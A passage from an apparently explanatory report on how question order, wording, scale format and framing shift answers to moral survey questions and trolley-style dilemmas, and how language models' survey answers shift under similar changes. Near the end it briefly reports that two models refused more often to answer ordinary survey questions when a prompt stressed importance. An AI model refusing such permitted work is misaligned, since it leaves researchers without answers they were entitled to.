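If satisficing is the cause, the effect should be strongest among people who find the task hardest. Order significantly changed the results for the first three and last three qualities on the list among people with little education and a small vocabulary, but for only one of those six among people with some college education and a large vocabulary. Differences in sample size explain part of that contrast, but most of the effects were also larger in the less educated group.

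The interviewers then asked for the three least important qualities, and the order made almost no difference to the answers. Krosnick and Alwin suggest that by then people knew the list and had fewer options left. People may also have had clearer views about which qualities mattered least. With either card, 75% put acting like a boy or a girl among the least important.

This experiment tested only lists that people read. *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann, 1992) describes many apparently inconsistent findings in the wider literature about when primacy or recency occurs.

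The World Values Survey has a similar question, in which respondents choose up to five of 11 qualities listed on a card. Interviewers must show the whole list rather than ask for a yes or no on each quality. Good manners is first on the card and obedience is last. King's College London's *Parenting priorities* reports that good manners is also the most popular choice in the UK, and that obedience has fallen to tenth. Primacy would produce that pattern, but so would a public that cares about manners and not much about obedience.

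The order could matter for the Inglehart-Welzel map too, because four of the qualities make up one of its components, the autonomy index. The index contrasts people who pick obedience and religious faith with people who pick independence and determination (see *Inglehart’s values*). The card lists independence second, determination eighth, religious faith ninth and obedience eleventh. Primacy would therefore make every population look somewhat more independent-minded, with a larger shift in countries where more people satisfice.

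### The usual size of the effect

Most moral questions offer far fewer than 13 options. The largest collection of evidence on questions with few options is *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007), which analysed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys between 1995 and 2000. In each experiment, interviewers read two options in one order to a random half of the sample and in the opposite order to the rest.

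On average, an option gained 2.2 percentage points when it came last, a form distance of about 0.02. The recency effect was statistically significant in 19% of the experiments, and fewer than 2% had a significant primacy effect. A typical experiment had 853 people, so the difference between its two halves has a standard error of about 3.4 points. An effect of 2 points will usually not be statistically significant in a single experiment of that size.

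The recency effect averaged 2.9 points among people who had not finished high school and 0.6 among people with at least some college education. It was about 2 points stronger when the options were whole sentences instead of single words. It was about 1.5 points weaker for questions that sounded complete before the options came, such as "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton?", than for questions that told people to wait for the options. Holbrook and colleagues think that people start forming an answer when the interviewer pauses before the options. In recordings of another survey, interviewers paused for 0.38 seconds before the options and 0.32 seconds between two options, but the difference was only marginally significant.

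These figures come mostly from political questions. Elections and candidates account for 152 of the experiments and the Clinton scandals for another 98, while only six concern the death penalty. The figures also don't apply to questions that people read, where researchers expect primacy. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reverses the options for language models and compares the results with this human pattern.

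The interview mode determines whether people read or hear a question. It can also shift answers because some people are reluctant to tell an interviewer that they approve of casual sex or abortion. Wave 7 of the World Values Survey was mainly face to face, but Australia and Japan used the web and post, and the United States used the web and telephone. Schaeffer and Presser (2003), in *The Science of Asking Questions*, add that seeing a rating scale may help people use its full range. A gap between Japan and a country with face-to-face interviews could therefore come partly from differences in privacy or in how people saw the scale. Comparing waves of a survey that changed its mode, as the General Social Survey did in 2021, doesn't isolate the effect of mode, because opinion may also have changed between waves. Measuring that effect on a moral question requires assigning people to modes at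 random.

### Rating and ranking

Choosing the three best qualities is a form of ranking, so people have to put some qualities above others, whereas rating lets them call every quality important. In 1980, the General Social Survey randomly assigned a third of its sample to rate the 13 qualities on a five-point scale from "not at all important" to "extremely important", and gave the rest the ranking task.

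*The Measurement of Values for Children* gives results for 973 parents who rated or ranked qualities in children. The two methods put the qualities in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97, and honesty came first in both. But 25% of the parents who rated the qualities called it extremely important for a child to be neat and clean, while only 6% of those who ranked them put this among the top three.

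The size of the difference depends on how one converts ratings into ranks. One can treat "extremely important" as equivalent to "among the top three". Honesty then gets 66% with either method, and the gap across all 13 qualities averages 11 points. However, parents who rated the qualities called an average of 4.4 of them extremely important, while those who ranked them picked exactly three. One can instead calculate each quality's share of all "extremely important" ratings or top-three picks. Honesty then changes more than any other quality, falling from 22% with ranking to 15% with rating, and the total variation distance is 0.17.

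Some people put little effort into rating. In *Satisficing*, Krosnick and Alwin (1987) found that almost 10% of the people in the rating group gave all 13 qualities the same rating, and another 11% gave the same rating to all but one or two. Less educated people varied their ratings less. Although the subject presumably mattered more to parents, they varied their ratings no more than people without children did.

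This affects how values appear to relate to each other. In the rankings, people who valued obedience and good manners tended to place less value on self-direction, which includes qualities such as curiosity and good judgment. In the ratings, the correlation between the two kinds of value was only −0.12. As Krosnick and Alwin removed people who gave similar ratings to everything, the correlation strengthened to as much as −0.47. They take this as evidence that satisficing had hidden the conflict between the values. But part of the change follows automatically from removing people who rated everything highly, since they rated both kinds of quality highly, and some of them may have meant it. Ranking also builds in some conflict, because picking obedience leaves one fewer pick for curiosity.

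Researchers disagree about whether ranking or rating is better. In the 1980 data, education, income and other background characteristics explained 44% of the variation in parents' values as measured by ranking and 27% as measured by rating. This favours ranking if one expects those characteristics to matter. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) argue in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* that ratings are more valid.

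Rating seems better than ranking for the justifiable battery, because acts don't compete for approval the way priorities do. Someone can consistently think that divorce and abortion are both always justifiable. But satisficing is hard to detect in these ratings, because a bored respondent who answers 1 for theft, bribery, wife-beating and terrorism gives the same answers as most attentive people would.

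### Points, labels and direction

The clearest evidence on the number of answer options for a moral question comes from the American telephone survey that accidentally asked twice about refusing service to gay and lesbian people. One version offered four levels of support and the other a plain yes or no, and the results were within 2 points of each other. This is reassuring, but the groups were small and the yes/no version always came later in the interview. The General Social Survey's experiments on scales in the 1980s covered other subjects. Dempsey, in *Measuring Political Ideology and Social Status*, compared American and European scales, and Peterson (1985), in *Confidence*, examined how many categories to use.

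A question can also name both answers or only one. *Web survey experiments on fully balanced, minimally balanced and unbalanced rating scales* (Liu and Cho, 2016) tested 16 questions in four versions. One version named both sides, as in "right direction or wrong direction", two used "or not", and one named only one side. Three of the questions were about the rights of homosexual people. The share who would allow a homosexual person to teach was between 93% and 96% in all four versions, and answers to the other two questions varied by no more than 3 points. Only one of the 16 questions, on following the news, showed a significant difference between versions, which is about as many as would be expected by chance. Liu and Cho had expected this, because people answering online can see both options whatever the question names. However, almost everyone favoured allowing a homosexual person to give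 a speech or teach, which left little room for the wording to affect answers to those two questions.

Labels can matter much more, at least outside morality. In an experiment published in 1991, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked Germans how successful they had been in life, on an 11-point scale with words only at the ends. When the numbers ran from 0 to 10, 34% of people placed themselves at the midpoint or below. When they ran from −5 to +5, only 13% did. The form distance (total variation) is at least 0.21, although only the numbers differed. People seem to have read −5 as failure, but 0 on the 0 to 10 scale as a mere lack of success.

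The justifiable scale also labels only its ends. Labeling every point, with phrases such as "justifiable in most cases", might produce quite different answers. The life-success experiment can't show how different, because people may interpret "never" and "always" more consistently than they interpret degrees of success.

Most of the evidence on scale direction also comes from non-moral questions. One of the early experiments, by Belson in 1966, appeared in a journal of advertising research. On the justifiable scale, 1 always means "never". If people read from that end and stop at the first number that seems acceptable, their ratings will be too strict, but the effect may be small. If one person in ten stopped two steps early, the normalised Wasserstein distance would be only 0.02.

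### The middle, "don't know" and "not a moral issue"

Schuman and Presser found in their American experiments that offering a middle position typically raised the share who chose it by 10 to 20 percentage points, while the balance between the two sides stayed much the same. Tjuatja and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, write that researchers expect people to move to the mild answers on either side when a survey removes the middle option.

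A scale from 1 to 10 has no middle number, since its midpoint is 5.5, but many people treat 5 as the middle. In the Swiss experiment, among respondents who saw the whole list, three times as many rated euthanasia 5 as rated it 6. A 5 may mean that the act is right in about half of cases, that the respondent is torn, or that they have no view. An explicit "don't know" option would separate out only some of those with no view, because they tend to split between the middle option and "don't know" when a survey offers both.

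Leaving out a "don't know" option can change how answers to different questions are related, as well as the percentage giving each answer. In *Satisficing*, Krosnick and Alwin describe an experiment by Schuman and Presser that asked whether Russian leaders wanted to get along with the United States and whether Arab nations were working for peace with Israel. Without a "no opinion" option, people who said yes to one question usually said yes to the other. When the option was offered, this relationship disappeared among those who still gave an opinion. Many people without a view had apparently given the same answer to both questions when they had no way to opt out. People may be less likely to lack a view on abortion than on these foreign policy questions.

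"It depends" differs from "don't know", since someone can be sure that abortion is right in some cases and wrong in others. According to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), interviewers recorded "depends on situation" when people volunteered it, but not in every country. On the justifiable scale, someone who thinks it depends has to choose a number between the two ends.

In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, people in 25 countries judged nine behaviours as morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. The US version used "morally wrong" instead of "morally unacceptable". Everyone had three choices, so we can't tell from the results how people would have answered with only two. Without the third option, some who don't see drinking alcohol as a moral issue would presumably call it acceptable, while others might refuse to answer. Adding an option can also reveal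 views that people couldn't express with the original choices, such as a preference for treating everyone equally in dilemmas about driverless cars.

### Converting one format into another

Total variation distance and Wasserstein distance both require two sets of answers with the same options, so neither can directly compare a three-option question with a two-option one, or a ten-point scale with a yes/no question. A researcher first has to decide which answers count as equivalent, and the data don't determine which ones do.

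French views on extramarital affairs show how much can depend on it. In 2013, 47% of French people told Pew that affairs were morally unacceptable and 40% that they were not a moral issue, according to Christian Today's *Most countries still look down on adultery*. The remaining 13% called affairs acceptable or gave no clear answer. Suppose that a model has only two options, and calls affairs unacceptable in 60% of its answers:

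| Rule for "not a moral issue" | French people who condemn affairs | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as "acceptable" | 47% | 0.13, model too strict |
| Divide it equally between the other two | 67% | 0.07, model too lenient |
| Leave it out | At least 78% | At least 0.18, model too lenient |

One reason to count people who see no moral issue as accepting the act is that they don't condemn it. Religion News Service groups the two answers this way when it reports that most people in most European countries called abortion acceptable or not a moral issue. But these people also declined to make the judgement that a two-option question requires, which is a reason to leave them out. Dividing them equally between the two options is a guess about what they would have said.

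The same choice determines whether Pew's or Gallup's American respondents were more permissive about assisted dying. In Pew's poll, 35% called it morally wrong and 29% said it was not a moral issue, while 40% called it morally wrong in Gallup's. Counting the 29% as accepting it makes Pew's respondents more permissive than Gallup's, but excluding them raises the share of Pew's respondents who called it morally wrong to 49% and makes Pew's the stricter group.

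Converting answers to another format distorts a comparison much less when both sets of answers start in the same format. In the Swiss experiment, turning the ten-point ratings of euthanasia into yes or no requires deciding how to count people who chose 5. If they count as a no, 65% of people given the whole list and 53% of people given the split list find euthanasia justifiable. If they count as a yes, the figures are 81% and 71%. The choice moves each percentage by 17 or 18 points but changes the form distance only from 0.12 to 0.11.

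## Laboratory experiments with moral dilemmas

In this research, a moral dilemma is a short story that ends in a choice between two bad outcomes. The best known is the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In a later version, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. People tend to accept pulling the switch but reject pushing the man. Many tests of AI models use dilemmas like these instead of survey questions about abortion or tax cheating. Psychologists have been varying the form of dilemmas since at least 1981, and people's verdicts often change when the form does.

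### Which case comes first

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people sets of dilemmas in one order or the reverse. They concluded that order mattered when all the dilemmas in a set were of one kind, but had no major effect in two more varied sets. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, reanalysed the data and found that order had changed some answers in the varied sets too. On a scale from −5 to +5, average agreement with pulling the switch was 2.9 when that case came first and 1.5 when it followed two medical dilemmas in which a healthy person dies to save five patients. This difference of 1.4 points corresponds to a form distance of at least 0.14.

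In a 2008 experiment by Lanteri and two colleagues, 94% of people called pulling the switch morally acceptable when they judged it first, and 78% did when they judged it after the push. Just under half accepted the push in either order.

Wiegmann and colleagues saw a pattern in these results. Order seemed to affect only verdicts on acts that people normally accept, and only straight after an act that they reject. To test this, they wrote five versions of the trolley problem that lead from the switch to the push in small steps, with three workers to save instead of five. They gave the versions to 50 people in Göttingen, half in each order. Another 100 students had judged one version each. The table shows how many people disagreed with the act:

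| Version | Judged alone | Sequence starting with the switch | Sequence starting with the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the switch | 15% | 32% | 68% |
| "Run over" | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| "Redirect" | 30% | 40% | 72% |
| Open a trapdoor under the man | 40% | 52% | 80% |
| Push the man | 80% | 76% | 80% |

Most people approved of pulling the switch when that dilemma came first, but most disapproved when it came after the push, a form distance of 0.36. Of the 20 people who started by rejecting the push, only three then approved of pulling the switch. Of the 17 who started by accepting the switch, 11 then rejected the push.

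With 25 people in each group, the true shift on the switch case could be anywhere from about 10 to 62 points. The first row shows how noisy the data are. In the first two columns, 15% of one group and 32% of the other disagreed, although nobody in either group had seen another case before judging the switch.

Wiegmann and colleagues offer two explanations. People who forbid something may feel that they need a reason, such as "you must not kill an innocent person", and then apply that reason to the next case. The push may also provoke a strong emotion that carries over. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right. Both describe assimilation, in which rejecting one act makes people reject the next. In the Norwegian experiment on assisted dying, rating the most controversial cases first instead made people more accepting of the milder ones. Researchers therefore can't predict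 the direction of an order effect just from knowing which case people find worse.

### Moral philosophers

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order of the cases affected professional philosophers no less than people outside universities, even though many philosophers have known these cases for years. Among philosophers, 54% gave the switch and the push the same rating when the switch came first, and 73% did when the push came first. For people outside universities, the figures were 53% and 68%.

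The order of the cases even affected whether philosophers endorsed a general principle. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. It would justify treating the two trolley cases differently. Of the philosophers who saw the switch case first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw the push case first.

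In 2015 the same two researchers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, looked for conditions that would shrink the effect. *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to think about variants of the case and other ways of describing it. The people who had to wait took about twice as long as the rest.

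On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), the switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a form distance of at least 0.17. The push moved much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. Order therefore affected the push too, but a sample of 50 would have had little chance of detecting a shift that small.

Neither training in philosophy nor the enforced reflection measurably reduced the order effects. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or a stable opinion about them, shifted about as much as the others. Among ethics specialists, the share who rated both cases the same rose from 26% to 56% when the switch case came second. The rise among other philosophers was smaller, from 42% to 52%, but there were only 99 specialists, so the difference could be chance.

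The result about the doctrine of double effect did not replicate. This time, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing the switch case first and 62% after the other order. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, call the question of expertise "anything but settled". Ethicists in their study showed some of the five biases tested, with a slight advantage over laypeople in some cases.

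An order effect doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. A person who has just rejected the push may see no important difference between it and the switch, and reject the switch too to be consistent. But many of the same people would have accepted the switch if it had come first, so a benchmark built on these verdicts has to specify the order.

### "Wrong", "forbidden" and "should"

Researchers also use different words when they ask for a verdict. *Wording effects in moral judgments* (O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2010) reports an experiment in which 740 US adults judged 15 stories, including three trolley cases, incest, cannibalism and a drunk driver. They rated their agreement with statements such as "turning the train was wrong" from 1 to 9. Each person's statements all used one randomly chosen term, such as "wrong", and for half of the people the word "morally" came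 before it.

Across all the stories, the average was 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". The largest of these gaps implies a form distance of at least 0.04. The terms mattered more for acts that were taboo or disgusting but didn't obviously hurt anyone. Two stories about sloppy eating averaged 4.09 without "morally" and 3.37 with it, a distance of only about 0.09, perhaps because people find bad table manners wrong in some sense but not immoral. In the same experiment, reversing the order of the trolley cases moved their average from 3.73 to 4.90, a distance of about 0.15.

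O'Hara and colleagues conclude that researchers can legitimately compare studies that use different terms. That seems fair for the four terms they tested, which all express disapproval of an act, but it doesn't cover questions about what someone should do.

Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, asked 660 people about dilemmas in which a small wrong prevents a greater harm. Each person judged the act on six seven-point scales: whether it was wrong, blameworthy, impermissible or unacceptable, whether the agent should do it, and whether it was the best action. "Should" and "best action" produced harsher judgments than the other four. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal suggest that these two terms draw attention to weighing harms against benefits, and that people judge more harshly because they don't want to appear cold.

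A simpler explanation is that the terms differ in meaning, since an act can be permissible without being what one ought to do. In Lanteri's experiment, 94% of people who saw the switch first called pulling it acceptable, but only 34% called it obligatory. That 60-point gap is larger than any order effect here. The difference in meaning doesn't explain every result, though. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal cite another experiment in which more people said the trolley should be diverted than said diverting it was permissible.

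Their participants also saw all six terms together, which may have led them to look for distinctions. O'Hara's design is the better guide when a survey or prompt uses only one term.

The experiment also varied the law. The average judgment was 3.4 when the story said the act was legal and 4.4 when it said the act carried a four-year jail sentence. The shift was largest for "impermissible", which some people may understand as a legal term. However, this difference between terms disappeared in a second analysis that grouped the answers by dilemma.

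### Lives saved and lives lost

Psychologists have studied the choice between describing outcomes as lives saved or lives lost far more than any other kind of wording. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people and offered a choice between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the certain option was worded this way, 72% of participants chose it. When it was worded as 400 people dying, 22% did, a form distance of 0.50.

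Academics react in much the same way. In the 2015 study, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described deaths, and 32% did when they described lives saved. For other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. One possible defence of this shift is that people hear "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better than the researchers intended. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts on framing, who should know that the numbers are exact, also showed the effect.

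McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 146 experiments of this kind, with 49,564 participants. They report the average effect as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. In experiments where each person saw only one wording, d was 0.50. If answers follow a bell curve with the same spread under both wordings, the total variation distance between them is

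$$TV=2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)-1$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A d of 0.50 therefore means a form distance of about 0.20.

The published average is probably too high. Small studies with weak results were largely missing, and many of the published results were barely statistically significant. Adding 93 estimates for the missing results reduced d to 0.22, or a distance of about 0.09. That figure is rough too, because the method assumes that unbiased results would be symmetrical around their average, and the effects varied widely between studies.

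The disease problem and its variants also supply 207 of the 243 estimates in one of the comparisons. If every estimate counts equally, the averages that McDonald and colleagues give for different groups of scenarios suggest an uncorrected d of only about 0.3 for the other 36. Their analysis leaves out order effects, which may have a different average size.

### Do these effects make moral intuitions unreliable?

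The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-wrote both the meta-analysis and the study of verdict terms, uses such findings to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without being inferred from anything else. He reasons that if people judge an act right under one description and wrong under an equivalent one, at least one of the verdicts must be mistaken. Anyone who knows that moral intuitions shift like this, he concludes, shouldn't trust them without a supporting argument.

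Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that the answer depends on how often framing changes people's verdicts. No one expects eyesight, for instance, to be perfectly reliable, and Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of a belief too unreliable to be justified has a 45% chance of error. Demaree-Cotton collected results from earlier experiments, mostly on order effects, and treated the difference in responses between two versions as the chance that a person's verdict depended on the version. The 30 significant effects averaged 20 percentage points. She concludes that about 80% of judgments would have stayed the same, which she considers reliable enough for at least provisional trust.

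Her gaps are form distances in percentage points, so they can be used directly in comparisons with AI models. But the average of 0.20 leaves out 12 comparisons in her table that showed no significant effect. Including them lowers the average to about 0.16.

As an estimate of how many people would change their minds, the 20% has a more serious problem, which McDonald and colleagues point out in part. Changes in opposite directions cancel out. If shares x and y say yes to the two versions, the share who would answer differently lies between

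$$|x-y|\quad\text{and}\quad\min(x+y,\;2-x-y)$$

Lanteri's figures of 94% and 78% mean that between 16% and 28% of judgments were unstable. The Göttingen figures of 68% and 32% mean that between 36% and 100% were. The 80% figure is therefore the largest share of judgments that could have been stable.

An experiment in Demaree-Cotton's table shows how much cancelling can hide. People read about someone who can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Among non-philosophers, 19% thought that the person was obliged to shoot when the story said "you" and 53% when it said "Jim". Among philosophers, the shares were 36% for "you" and 9% for "Jim". In a sample with equal numbers of both groups, the two versions would differ by less than 4 points, although at least 30% of people would have changed their answer. (Demaree-Cotton doubts that this is a framing effect at all, since people know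 things about themselves that they don't know about Jim.)

The two sides also disagree about what counts as a moral judgment. Demaree-Cotton excludes the original disease problem because it asks which programme people favour, not which is morally right, whereas the meta-analysis relies on it heavily. She also expects framing to matter less for everyday issues on which people hold strong views, such as decisions about abortion. The order effects on abortion answers in national surveys are some evidence against this, although respondents may have understood the question differently in each order.

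More general moral intuitions may be less sensitive to framing. In *Intuitions about moral relevance*, Dabbagh discusses a study in which framing didn't affect people's views about which features of a case matter morally. The remaining disagreement is about how reliable a belief has to be, and more data won't settle it. A strict standard could also rule out memory and careful reasoning, which are sensitive to order as well. The dispute matters less for matching a model to an answer distribution, because only the net shift in answers changes the distribution.

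### The Moral Machine

By far the largest collection of human verdicts on dilemmas comes from the Moral Machine, a website about driverless cars. Visitors saw a car that was about to kill one of two groups and chose which group should die. The groups differed in nine respects, including number, age, sex and social status. More than 2.3 million people made about 40 million decisions in ten languages. On average they preferred to spare women over men, the young over the old, and the rich over the poor.

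Visitors had to choose one of the two groups. Suppose that 90 people out of 100 think a victim's sex shouldn't matter and the other 10 would spare the woman. If the 90 choose at random, about 55 of the 100 will spare her. If 54 of the 90 pick her because they have to pick someone, 64 of the 100 will spare her. Both results look like a public preference for sparing women, even though 90 of the 100 think sex shouldn't matter.

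In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) also let people choose to treat everyone equally, and most did. They conclude that forcing a choice created the apparent preference for inequality.

The Moral Machine researchers replied that the new option used loaded language, because equality sounds good and fewer people would choose the same policy if it were described less favorably. They pointed to Bigman and Gray's second study, which used less positive wording. On half of the questions, the share choosing equal treatment was 16 to 27 points lower than in the first study. They also mentioned unpublished data from the website, where visitors who had finished their 13 decisions could set a slider for each of the nine factors.

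The reply shows that the share of people who want equal treatment depends on the wording. If nothing else differed between the studies, the form distance on those questions is at least 0.16. That doesn't make the forced choices a good measure of what people want, because a majority as large as the one in the first study could lose 16 points and still be a majority. "Equal treatment" is also vague, because cars that ignore the victims' sex and age would still kill different people depending on whether they toss a coin, never swerve or always save the larger group.

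In 2024, Kazuhiro Takemoto compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 with the human forced choices. Zhijing Jin and colleagues used the same choices as the human benchmark for MultiTP, which tests models on the dilemmas in over 100 languages. A model that refuses to choose between a man and a woman gives no usable answer in a two-option format, yet it may be closer to most people's views than a model that chooses.

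### Volunteers and national samples

The Moral Machine's visitors found the website themselves and tended to be young, male and college-educated. Millions of answers make the random error tiny but don't reduce this selection bias. The values surveys interview far fewer people in each country, but their probability samples are a much better guide to what people there think.

Self-selection matters less when measuring the effect of a question's form. Random assignment makes the comparison fair among the volunteers, but other people might not react as strongly. McDonald and colleagues found no significant difference in framing effects between students and non-students, or between online and in-person experiments. This is mildly reassuring, although neither a group of non-students nor an online panel is a national sample.

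Familiarity with an issue seems to protect answers from order effects less than one would expect. Most people have opinions about abortion, while few have ever considered pushing a man off a bridge. Yet the order effects in the larger trolley experiments, about 0.15 to 0.17, fall between those for the pair of abortion questions, which were 0.13 in the original American survey and 0.21 in Germany.

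Researchers found all these effects by looking for them in closely related questions. When survey researchers checked hundreds of ordinary questions, order rarely mattered. A similar check of dilemmas would have to vary many unrelated stories, but the experiments here mostly reuse the trolley and disease dilemmas. The values surveys also keep their questions in much the same form for years, whereas each laboratory writes its own dilemmas and chooses their order and the word for "wrong".

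## The same changes put to language models

One of the first large tests of question form on language models found that the letter in front of an answer could affect a model's choice more than the answer itself. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey, about topics such as sex, schooling and income, with the options labelled A, B and so on. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The researchers recorded the probabilities of the answer letters instead of having the models write replies, and rescaled those probabilities to add up to 100%.

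All the models leaned towards the answer labelled A, even when it wasn't at the top of the list. The bias was strongest in smaller models, those with a few billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or fewer. To remove the bias, the researchers averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options. Base models, which haven't yet been trained to follow instructions, then split almost evenly between the options on every question. People's answers don't split this way. For example, most Americans say no when the survey asks whether they have given birth in the past year.

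This can mislead. Suppose, for example, that a model gives the letter A a probability of 80% whichever answer is beside it. Its measured probability of "yes" is then 80% when A is "yes" and 20% when A is "no". The form distance is 0.60, although the content of the answers has no effect on the model's choice. Averaging the two orders gives 50%, which would match a population that happened to be evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found this pattern in opinion surveys, where models seemed to best represent the groups whose answers were closest to an even split.

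A model has no sex or income, so an even split may be the most sensible answer it can give to the census questions. Tjuatja and colleagues instead used opinion questions from a Pew panel to test whether models react to changes in a question's form as people do. They tested nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families with five changes that earlier experiments had shown to affect people: inviting the respondent to agree, swapping "not allow" and "forbid", reversing the options, adding "don't know", and adding a middle option. They drew 50 answers to each version of each question. As a control, they introduced typing errors and scrambled letters, which people generally ignore.

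No model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's for all five changes, and every model's answers shifted significantly after at least some of the typing errors. The largest Llama 2 model came closest to the human pattern, but typing errors still shifted its answers to the questions used to test three of the five changes. The chat versions of Llama 2, which had extra training based on human ratings, reacted less than the base versions to the changes that sway people and more to the typing errors.

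Nobody asked people these exact pairs of questions, though. Tjuatja and colleagues took the expected direction from older experiments on other questions, and some of their pairs change more than the presentation. In one version of a question about voting, it is "a privilege that comes with responsibilities" and can be limited, while in the other it is a fundamental right that "should not be forbidden in any way". Someone who thinks voting is a fundamental right that prisoners may lose could reject both statements. People's answers to these pairs might therefore not have followed the expected pattern either.

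### World Values Survey questions in altered versions

In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) ran the same kind of test on nine models, using 62 questions from wave 7 of the World Values Survey. They changed the questions and answer options in ten ways and collected over 167,000 answers, about 300 per model for each question.

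All nine models favoured the last option, although the researchers had expected them to favour the first, as people do when they read a list. When the researchers reversed the list, the option that moved from first to last became much more popular. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, its share rose by over 2,000%. The final share may still have been small, since a 2,000% increase could be a rise from 0.5% to 10.5% or from 4% to 84%.

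This recency effect doesn't contradict the earlier bias towards the letter A, because reversing the list changed the options' positions but not their labels. "Very important" was still numbered 1 even when it came last. The reversal also moved "don't know" from the end of the list to the beginning, so the test is cleanest for the option that was originally first, the only substantive one that moved from one end of the list to the other.

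A model with a strong recency bias poorly represents people who read a show card or fill in a web questionnaire, because they should favor the earlier answers rather than the later ones. Even in American telephone polls, the recency effect averaged only about 2 points.

Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, list how often each model's answers stayed fully robust, meaning that the change to the question left them intact:

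| Model | Options reversed | Random typing errors | Synonyms | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69% | 68% | 60% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 52% | 58% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 58% | 71% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 53% | 50% | 71% | 53% |
| Yi-1.5 6B | 47% | 50% | 65% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32% | 48% | 55% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 32% | 32% | 16% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10% | 10% | 23% | 10% |
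| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 5% | 13% | 2% |

Rupprecht and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally steadier. The difference between larger and smaller models is very large within the Llama family, but Mistral, with only 7 billion parameters, did about as well as Gemini. Even the two largest models changed some of their answers on a third to a half of the questions. For Llama 3.3 70B, a few wrong letters were about as disruptive as reversing the order of the answers.

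The paraphrase column is the hardest to interpret. Another model wrote the paraphrases, and Rupprecht and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of the questions may have changed. If it did, a model that gave a different answer didn't make a mistake.

According to Kang, a 2026 version expands the study to 18 models and 334,800 simulated interviews, and finds recency in almost all the models, rather than in all of them as the original did.

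Other effects seen in people appeared only in some models. Offering a middle option drew the answers of Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini and Mistral towards the centre of the scale, much as it does with people, but had inconsistent effects or none on the smaller models. Removing the "don't know" option moved the answers of a few small models slightly towards the centre and barely affected the larger ones. Adding the sentence "This is very important to my research!" made Qwen and Yi refuse to answer more often, although it was presumably meant to reduce refusals.

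Robustness also fell as scales got longer, so Rupprecht and colleagues recommend short ones. The justifiable battery has ten points, which makes it one of the less stable formats. But a longer scale also leaves more room for trivial changes, and a change from 7 to 8 counts against a model as much as a change from "never" to "always". *The Generation Gap* (2024), which put 249 World Values Survey questions to language models with eight different prompts, suggests that much of the instability is of this mild kind. The answers were inconsistent on 56.3% of the questions, yet on 95.5% of them more than half of the answers fell on a single option or its neighbours. Total variation distance would treat much of this as serious disagreement, while Wasserstein distance would not.

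Translation also changes the form of a question. *LLMs and Cultural Values* tested ten models in 11 languages on 63 items from the World Values Survey and another values questionnaire. Changing the prompt language and telling the model to take a particular country's perspective both shifted the answers, but neither overcame the models' systematic bias. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared opinion questions with factual ones and found that robustness depends on the type of question, the kind of change and the model. A single robustness score for a model would hide the differences between question types and kinds of change.

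### One question at a time or the whole list

Kreutner and colleagues tested whether it matters that models usually get survey questions one at a time. They used questions from an American election study that ask how warmly people feel towards various groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave ten models the profiles of 7,530 respondents and asked the models 16 questions in three ways: each in a fresh conversation, one after another in the same conversation, and all in one prompt.

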